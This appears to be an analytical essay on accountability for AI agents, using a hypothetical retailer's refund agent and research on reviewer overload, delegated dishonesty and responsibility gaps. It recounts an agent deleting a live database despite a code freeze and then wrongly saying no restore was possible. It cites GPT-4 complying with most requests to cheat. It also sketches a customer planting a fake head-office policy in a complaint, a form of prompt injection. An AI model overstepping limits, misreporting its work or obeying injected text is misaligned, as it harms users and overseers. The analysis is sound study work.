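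Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding checks can leave the reviewer understanding less. A row of green ticks takes a second to read and the code takes many minutes, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will rely on the ticks, and will spend less time on the code as more ticks are added. They also expect that, over time, a team used to approving from the ticks will stop reading the code as a normal part of review, and its reviewers will get worse at it even if their hours stay the same. The approval log does not show this change, because it records the same signature whether the reviewer read all of the code or none of it.

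On the refund desk, the platform team might add ticks confirming that the order exists, the amount matches the price, and the request came within 30 days. A refund request for a coat the customer never returned would still get all three ticks.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe an even weaker signal in a schematic example, where a program searches an agent's output for the words "tests: pass" and accepts them as proof that the tests ran. If something later breaks, the reviewer points to the pipeline, whose record refers back to the agent's report, and nobody involved both authorised the change and understood it.

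The argument is plausible for a check that only adds a tick, but some checks do part of the reviewer's work. A check built by the platform team to match each refund against the warehouse record would have stopped the coats. It might also cut the reviewer's time per case from four minutes to two, which would double her capacity to 195 cases. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that such improvements move the threshold, and they do not dispute that checks catch errors. But their claim that reviewers shift their attention from the code to the ticks is empirical, and their evidence for it is older research on people's trust in automation.

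### How far the model holds

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements of their own. They leave τ uncalibrated and say their argument depends only on its existence. This is partly fair, since nobody needs a precise value to see that 4.7 seconds is too short. But without one, a manager cannot use the model to determine whether the danger starts at twice a reviewer's capacity or only at five times.

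The supposed phase transition also depends on the reviewer dividing her time evenly among the refunds. She could instead read 97 properly and sign the other 4,903 unread. The 97 would still have an owner who understood them. As volume grew, the share of refunds with such an owner would shrink steadily rather than collapse at a particular load.

If the reviewer picks cases at random and reads them properly, she also learns about the cases she doesn't read. Suppose the 300 coat refunds were spread evenly over the weekend, making up 3 per cent of each day's refunds. A reviewer who read 97 random refunds on Saturday would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Managers have long relied on samples like this to answer for work they did not inspect. But sampling is poor at catching isolated errors. If only one of the day's 5,000 refunds were wrong, a reviewer reading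 the same number would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from those "on the loop", who step in on exceptions, and those "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. Romanchuk and Bondar's result concerns people in the loop. A manager who answers for the overall error rate is over the loop, and the result's third and fifth conditions exclude her by assumption. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this, since they propose batch-level ownership as one redesign.

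Sampling an agent's work differs from sampling a clerk's. When the team lead spot-checked her clerks, a clerk had looked at every refund she skipped and could explain it if she asked, whereas nobody has looked at the agent's unsampled refunds. She also can't correct the agent when a sample turns up errors, as she could correct a clerk.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for much the same problem and adds that reviewers' capacity can fall over time. Repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and they may lose the skills and knowledge they need for the work. Four minutes a case might then be enough in January but too little by December, even if the number of cases stays the same.

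### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the developer merges them into the product. Among developers active for at least three months, the monthly average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

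The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on about 21 per cent of pull requests, down from about 39 per cent. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

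This is broadly what Romanchuk and Bondar would predict. Reviewers had more to approve, and most of the extra approvals were silent. But the company also stopped requiring human approval for some changes, which their model leaves out. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects nobody has reversed, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. A low reversal rate is also weaker evidence when fewer people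 read the code, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses it.

The study provides much less evidence about understanding, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, and a comment may be trivial. Even before the mandate, about six in ten pull requests drew no written comment from a human reviewer. But a developer had usually written the code then and could explain it, even if the reviewer had not read it. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. Its records do not show whether the developers who submitted these could have explained them, which is what Romanchuk and Bondar would want to know.

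One study, by He and colleagues, suggests that reviewers were at least as careful with AI-written changes as with others once they got to them. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written ones less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of change, including code with no trace of AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged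 pull requests that people produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Romanchuk and Bondar assume that a reviewer with enough time will understand what she approves. Recent experiments suggest that this is too generous.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality, and participants decided for themselves when to move on. They fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

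Few participants had simply trusted the checks. They did some further checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

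Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, but the difference still suggests that a fixed allowance of four minutes would be too short for the harder cases. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only a hint. If it holds up, people reviewing a refund agent that is usually right may miss many of its errors.

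The share of silent defects fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. It also depended on skill, with beginners fixing about 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The overall result, 28 of 71, is therefore not a general rate for human reviewers.

In medicine too, expertise reduced the problem but did not solve it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

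Training people to use AI may not stop them from accepting its errors. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had taken such training and could consult the AI model or ignore it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, while those given advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent.

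A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that browses the web for its user. In their first study, people using the existing display missed small errors with large effects. Ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy explanation beside each refund could likewise make the retailer's reviewer more confident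 in a wrong decision.

The effort of saying no also influences reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested values for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables in the companies' reports. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A refund desk would create the same incentive if approving took one click and refusing required a written reason. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, so the retailer's choice of reviewer could matter as much as her instructions.

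Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in that experiment, but it did help in another study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them rely on the AI less and answer more accurately, although they still declined far less often than people without AI. Managers can therefore still have some influence on human reviewers through rewards and penalties, even if they cannot influence the agent that way.

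All of these experiments used errors that researchers had planted or tasks on which they expected the AI to fail, often with error rates far above what a company would tolerate in a working agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most empirical work on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks of this kind. The experiments also measured whether people caught errors without giving them a real workload, and no participant had to review 5,000 cases a day. He and colleagues did measure a real workload, but not whether reviewers understood the code. Since people missed errors even when they were not hurried, reviewers are unlikely to do better in a rush, but nobody has yet measured how much worse they do.

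### The moral crumple zone

If the reviewer signs 5,000 refunds and some turn out to be wrong, the log will show her name beside every one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names her position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

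Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began, that workers had been told to cut corners when testing valves, and that the designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

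She sees the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch an automated system and take over in an emergency, and public discussion of criminal charges soon centred on the driver.

These interpretations of a few famous accidents show what a responsibility vacuum can look like from outside, but not how often companies blame the wrong person. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a decision that nobody was in a position to answer for, while Elish describes how somebody ends up answering for it anyway. An investigator at the retailer would find the reviewer's signature beside each coat and might conclude that she had been careless. To judge her more fairly, the investigator would have to ask how many refunds she had to sign that day and which manager had decided that one person could do it.

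## Authority used at the wrong level, for the wrong purpose or for the wrong party

An AI agent can hold genuine permissions and still use them in ways that nobody entitled to decide agreed to, whereas a reviewer who signs refunds without reading them is at least using a power the retailer meant her to have. The agent can commit sums that only a senior executive may commit, pursue an end for which the organisation never granted the power, or carry out the wishes of someone with no right to direct it. Misusing authority in these ways makes it harder to find who should answer, because the person entitled to decide may never have known there was a decision to make.

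### A $200 limit worth a million dollars a day

The retailer let each refund clerk pay up to $200 without approval, and it gave the agent the same limit. A clerk who also writes to customers handles about 60 requests a day.

| Who decides | Limit per refund | Requests a day | Most they can commit in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | $200 | 60 | $12,000 |
| The refund agent | $200 | 5,000 | $1,000,000 |

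Suppose only the chief operating officer may approve a million-dollar commitment, but an AI agent makes one without that approval. Someone on the platform team had copied a number from the clerks' rules into a settings page.

The payment system checks each refund against the copied $200 limit, which makes the limit look cautious, but the system never adds the refunds up. The retailer didn't need a check on the total when clerks issued refunds, because the speed at which they worked kept it down. That second limit was never written into the retailer's rules, so nobody noticed when it disappeared.

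In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a study of supply chains, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). The retailer could record both correctly and still miss the million dollars, because neither covers how many decisions the agent makes.

The old refund desk could also have paid out a million dollars a day. Handling 5,000 requests took about 84 clerks, and their limits added up to the same sum. But losing all of it would have required 84 people to make the same mistake on the same day. A single careless clerk would have needed five working days, handling only requests about unreturned coats, to issue the 300 refunds that the agent issued in a weekend. The agent applies one set of instructions to every request, so an engineer who rewrites one sentence of them can change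 5,000 decisions at once, and the $200 limit does not restrict that edit.

The million is an upper limit, but even if the average request is for $40, granting every one costs $200,000 a day, nearly seventeen times a clerk's maximum. A cap on the daily total would expose the problem, but someone with authority over that much money would have to set it.

### Permissions inherited from a user

An agent may also hold powers that nobody deliberately gave it. Elsayed and Jones (2026) report in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* that agents in large companies usually run in the "user context" of whoever created them, with that employee's access to systems and data. They interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

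An interviewee in healthcare explained that if an employee who is cleared to see patients' health records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not, the colleague can reach the records by asking the agent. Elsayed and Jones use the security term "blast radius" for how far the damage can spread when something goes wrong. If an attacker takes over such an agent, the blast radius includes everything its creator could reach.

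Suppose the retailer's engineer connected the refund agent through her own account, which can issue credits of up to $10,000 so that she can test the payment system. The $200 limit then exists only in the agent's instructions, but the team lead believes that the agent cannot refund more than that. If the agent misreads a price and refunds $9,000, the payment system will accept the refund and record the engineer as the person who issued it.

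Elsayed and Jones add that some companies have created thousands of agents with tools that need little or no programming, so employees without technical training can build them. Their interviewees feared agents that kept setting themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. Nearly all interviewees wanted companies to start by listing their agents and each one's owner.

The study records practitioners' worries and does not count incidents, so it is better evidence of how inherited permissions work than of how often they cause harm. Both authors work for Credo AI, a vendor of AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for perspectives that informed the findings. The survey found demand for the kind of controls such vendors sell, with 80 per cent of executives rating automated safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical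 and 76 per cent saying the same of audit trails.

### A goal that leaves the method unsaid

The retailer lets its agent refuse refunds so that it can turn down invalid claims. Suppose the head of customer service, under pressure over costs, asks the platform team to have the agent keep refunds below 3 per cent of sales. The agent begins refusing valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain. She gets the savings without having told anyone to cheat a customer. To get the same result from clerks, she would have had to tell them to refuse valid claims, or at least hint at it, and one of them might have objected.

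In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people seek more dishonesty when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. Participants watched ten private die rolls and received one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting sixes. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report them, and varied how people instructed the machine.

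| How participants reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

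The researchers attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to put the lie into words, whereas someone who writes a rule to cheat has to specify that a one becomes a six. Participants were probably not just confused about the outcome, at least with the training data, because a separate group mostly predicted correctly how a machine trained on each set would behave. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and deniability does not obviously explain.

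For the 15 per cent figure, only a dial set to full accuracy counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release on the research, says that between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent. That is still far more than in the group who reported for themselves.

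Companies mostly instruct agents in words, which made it harder than the dial did for people to ask for cheating without saying so. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model, they classed about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating. This was close to the result for explicit rules, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine. However, a written instruction can be as vague as a dial. For example, a refund target of 3 per cent of sales doesn't specify which customers should lose their refunds.

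GPT-4 was more likely than people to carry out dishonest requests. Researchers paid 975 people to act as human agents and follow the instructions they received. According to the Max Planck Institute, these people complied with 42 per cent of requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. In a similar test, participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 per cent of requests to evade the tax completely, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. Many of the people refused even though they lost money by doing so, so a manager who makes a dishonest request runs a risk of refusal with a human subordinate that she may not run with an AI agent.

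Köbis and colleagues found that safeguards helped, but general reminders about fairness worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting in the particular task, added to the end of the user's instructions. Somebody must foresee the misconduct to write such a ban. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often. The findings about the dial concern people's choices and do not depend on the model version.

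Participants in the experiments stood to gain only a few cents, and no superior could ask them why they had set the dial where they did. A manager who expects that question may behave better. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, since a company can keep a machine's instructions on file but not a spoken hint to an employee.

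At the retailer, though, the file would show only an ordinary cost target, which an honest manager who failed to foresee its effects might also have written. On Jaques's view, a manager answers for the output whatever she intended. But her superior is much less likely to ask about an ordinary target, because the savings look like good management until enough customers complain.

### The confused deputy

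A program can also use its authority for an outsider. The standard account is *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper in which the engineer Norm Hardy described an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Tymshare's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. He had no right to change that file, but the compiler could write to anything in the directory, so it overwrote the file and Tymshare lost the billing information.

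Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. Blocking the billing file by name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and Tymshare might add more. Hardy's solution was to make the user pass the file reference and the permission together, in a single object called a capability. A user without permission to change the billing file could not then have given the compiler a capability to change it.

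An employee's health-records agent is also a confused deputy when it uses its creator's clearance to answer a colleague. Agents that read outside content have a less clear-cut version of the problem. The refund agent receives both the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat only the retailer's text as instructions. A customer might write something that looks like a head-office notice saying loyal customers no longer need to return their coats. If the agent obeys it, the customer has approved his own refund with the retailer's authority. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

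A customer who plants a sentence in a complaint, posing as head office announcing a new policy, replaces the refund policy the agent applies, whereas one who falsely claims to have posted a coat back gives the agent bad facts but leaves the policy in force. An impostor can fool a clerk too, but a clerk knows that head office does not announce new policies in customers' complaints, and can ring the team lead if in doubt.

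The outsider may also be someone other than a customer. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried about agents that deal with other companies' agents, which may be connected to parties that the first company never authorised. Someone far along such a chain could persuade an agent to misuse its access, and the person who started the task would not see it.

Hardy's remedy would only partly help the retailer. The platform team could issue the agent a separate permission for each request, valid only for that order and only up to its price. A planted instruction could then no longer make the agent act on another customer's account. It could still make the agent grant the requested refund, because the retailer authorised the agent to decide that refund.

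### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles.

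Lemkin had repeatedly forbidden this. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", intended to prevent changes to live systems, and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

The warnings did not change what the agent could do. Replit used the same database for developing the app and for running it, so an agent that needed to change test data could also delete real data. SaaStr says this had never occurred to anyone there, and that Replit's architecture made a true code freeze impossible to enforce. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, so the database still carried out the agent's commands.

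When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its database queries returned no results. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and the agent's other statements that day were unreliable. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and could not restore any. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

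Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and accepted that it was Replit's problem. He wrote on 20 July that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He announced that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

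The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that Replit's introductory documentation described the restore function, and that "production" overstated what was a quickly built test project. These are fair reasons to doubt some of the details and to think that Lemkin should have kept real records out of the project. But Masad confirmed the central fact, that an agent doing development work could delete live data.

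The separation Masad announced is now standard. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change the live data. It can still redesign the development database, and Replit applies those changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but this protects the data only if the user understands the changes. In June 2026, Replit shut down databases that copied apps had shared under its older system. Replit's answer to SaaStr's complaint about the freeze was weaker. SaaStr says the planning mode lets users talk to the agent safely but does not truly enforce a freeze.

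Lemkin gave the orders but could not make the platform enforce them, and Replit, which controlled the agent's access, was not supervising his project. Elsayed and Jones write that regulators want the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent into action, to be responsible rather than the model's vendor. That rule is hard to apply here. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Replit as both developer and deployer and Lemkin among those harmed, but Lemkin had put the agent to work on SaaStr's data, and the underlying models came from a third company, Anthropic.

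### Whether better access control would be enough

A security engineer might see nothing new in this. Access control is the practice of deciding which people and programs may do what. Engineers have long advised giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Lemkin posted that the first rule his technology chief taught him was never to touch the production database. On this view, Replit broke an old rule, the retailer forgot to set a daily limit, and neither case needs a theory of accountability.

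Much of this objection is right. Separate databases, unlike warnings in capital letters, would have protected SaaStr's live records however the agent behaved. With its own account instead of the engineer's, the refund agent could not pay out $9,000 by accident. A company should take these steps before it considers who answers to whom.

But access control only limits what an agent can do, and the agent refunded all 300 coats within its limits. Each refund was for less than $200 and for a real order. The instruction to keep refunds below 3 per cent of sales would also pass every permission check, because refusing refunds is part of the agent's job. The retailer could prevent a repeat by checking refunds against the warehouse record, but somebody would first have to notice that this check was missing and have a reason to add it.

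An access list also does not show whether the person who granted a permission was entitled to do so. It may record that an engineer set the refund limit to $200 on a certain date, but not whether anyone with authority over a million dollars a day agreed to let an agent commit that much. Early in his paper, Hardy asks who is to blame for the lost billing file and traces the fault to the moment when "we" gave the compiler its extra permission. That is precise enough to repair a compiler, but a superior who wanted an explanation would need to know who decided to grant the permission and whether that person considered what else the compiler could then overwrite.

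Some companies require managers to confirm periodically that each account still needs its access, which gives every permission a named manager. But the platform team's manager could truthfully confirm every quarter that the refund agent needs access to the payment system without ever having to explain any of the refunds it issues.

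## Whether anyone is responsible when many people and systems contribute

Suppose the retailer reconstructs everything that led to the 300 unreturned coats. Procurement chose the vendor on price. The vendor updated its model, which made it slightly more likely to accept customers' claims. The head of customer service wrote a refund policy that didn't mention checking for returns, because clerks had always checked. An engineer turned the policy into instructions without connecting the agent to the warehouse record. The team lead noticed some odd refunds but had no way to pause the agent. Even knowing all this, the retailer might not be able to say who was responsible.

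### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. The case of the coats fits this description because several people contributed, but none did enough to stand out as the person responsible.

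Thompson wanted to judge each official's responsibility individually. He rejected both the view that the person at the top bears the moral responsibility for everything below and the view that only the group bears it. At the retailer, his approach would mean asking the engineer why she left out the warehouse record, without blaming her for the whole $54,000.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. In his cases, nobody could predict or control what the machine did. His argument runs roughly as follows:

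1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. An ordinary machine follows rules that its manufacturer fixed, so the manufacturer or the operator can meet this condition.
3. A learning machine can change its rules while it operates.
4. The manufacturer and the operator therefore cannot predict or control some of its actions.
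5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas could not close.

The third premise does not quite fit the refund agent, whose model may change only when the vendor updates it. The fourth can still hold, because developers can fail to predict what a model will do even if it doesn't learn while in use. The first premise is the weakest, since the argument depends on how much knowledge and control are enough for responsibility. The platform team can't predict what the agent will do with a particular coat, but it can measure how often the agent is wrong and limit what it pays out.

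Better records help with the problem of many hands because they show what each person did. In a responsibility gap, even perfect records would show only that everyone had acted sensibly. The coat example is mostly a problem of many hands, because an engineer could have foreseen that an agent without access to the warehouse record would not know whether a coat had been returned.

### Four gaps instead of one

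Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021) that Matthias's single gap covers several different problems.

| Gap | What is missing | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Everyone at the retailer took reasonable care, and the agent still paid for the coats |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own and each other's actions | The team lead cannot tell a customer why the agent refused her claim |
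| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from a public body | A tax office cannot explain why its agent rejected a return |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties to others, and the ability and motivation to fulfil them | The platform team keeps the agent running and gives no thought to the customers it refuses |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace these gaps to organisations and law as well as to technology, so better technology may close one gap and leave another open. If the agent gave a clear reason for each refusal, the team lead could explain the decision to the customer, but the platform team might still not think of refunds as its concern.

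An accountability gap inside a company most resembles the gap in public accountability, except that a superior takes the citizen's place. It can exist even when it is obvious who is to blame.

### Königs's reply

Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps deserve so much worry. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he asks those who fear them to specify when they occur and why they would matter. He considers two reasons for concern, bad consequences and violations of the rules of conduct in war, and finds neither convincing. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) classes him as a "deflationist", someone who thinks existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty about responsibility.

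The retailer, for example, can absorb the $54,000, fix the agent and compensate any customer it has wronged without first settling who deserves moral blame. If the next weekend's refunds are correct, leaving that question open has done the retailer little harm.

But existing institutions can handle the problem only if they give somebody a reason to fix the agent. At the retailer, the platform team could have fixed it on Friday but had no reason to. Königs's argument is therefore more reassuring about blame than about accountability, because even if a company doesn't need someone to blame, it still needs someone whose job is to explain the failure and prevent the next one.

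### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias. They claim to prove that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no legitimate way of dividing responsibility exists. Their model consists of people and AI agents who influence one another. For each type of outcome, it divides responsibility into shares, which can go to AI agents as well as to people. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

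- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given to the outcome, considering what they did and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must be larger than some set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

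The theorem applies only where influence runs in a loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. The retailer would have such a loop if a reviewer corrected the agent's recommendations and the agent adjusted later ones in response. C_min is the smallest such loop, and |C_min| is the number of people and AI agents in it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the share of the agent's beliefs that its supervisor could not work out. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.75 has a combined autonomy of 0.6. When several agents are in such loops, the theorem uses the lowest combined figure, written here as Λ.

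The proof then takes four steps:

1. For some outcomes that the loop produces, no member of the loop can have foresight greater than 1 − Λ.
2. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ either, so all the shares together cannot exceed |C_min| × (1 − Λ).
3. Nobody outside the loop affects these outcomes, so by attributability nobody outside can take a share.
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if |C_min| × (1 − Λ) is less than 1.

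Rearranging the last condition shows that division becomes impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|, a threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, for a loop of one reviewer and one agent, and 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, for a loop of three.

An agent with a combined autonomy of 0.6 is above the threshold in the loop of two. The reviewer and the agent can each take at most 0.4 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.2 with nobody. If a second reviewer joins the loop, the three can take up to 1.2, so none has to be left over. This result is odd given Thompson's problem, where adding people makes responsibility harder to assign.

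Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate the theorem with invented figures for autonomy (Λ). In their hospital, a physician works in a loop with two AI models, and Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67. In their trading firm, Λ is 0.621, just under the same threshold. If the firm's Λ rises to 0.7, 10 per cent of the responsibility for some outcomes is left unassigned.

### Whether the proof works

The algebra in the final step is correct, but several earlier steps do not hold up.

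The cap on foresight is the most serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga turn a limit on how much information a person has about the agent's behaviour into a limit on the probability that person can assign to an outcome. But someone with no inside information can still be nearly certain of a common outcome. Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 requests a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake. The chance of at least one wrong refund tomorrow is then about 99.3 per cent. The head of customer service can foresee that without knowing how the agent reasons or which refund will be wrong.

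The appendix makes a similar mistake about individual actions. It assumes that an observer can never correctly guess the part of an agent's behaviour that is hidden from them. The refund agent can only grant or refuse a refund, so someone tossing a coin would predict its decision correctly about half the time. For an agent with a combined autonomy of 0.6, the proof limits the observer's accuracy to 40 per cent.

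The threshold of 0.5 has another weakness. The proof argues that an AI agent cannot foresee the result of its own loop because the other AI agents in it are unpredictable. This argument does not apply to a loop with only one reviewer and one agent.

The proof also excludes managers by assumption. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga define the crucial outcome so that it depends only on the members of the loop, and conclude that nobody outside has any effect on it. But in a company, people outside the loop set the conditions inside it. If the head of customer service had lowered the agent's limit from $200 to $100, it could not have refunded any of the $180 coats, so she would have had a causal effect by Tibebu and Shemtaga's own definition.

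Even if all these problems were fixed, the axioms would conflict in cases that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose an engineer, acting alone, releases a change to an ordinary payment program. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will charge customers twice, and it does. The foreseeability axiom limits her share of responsibility to 0.2. Nobody else contributed, so nobody else can have a share, yet completeness requires the shares to total 1. The axioms therefore allow no legitimate division, although most people would hold her fully responsible because she knowingly took the risk. The example also contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that systems without a loop are always governable.

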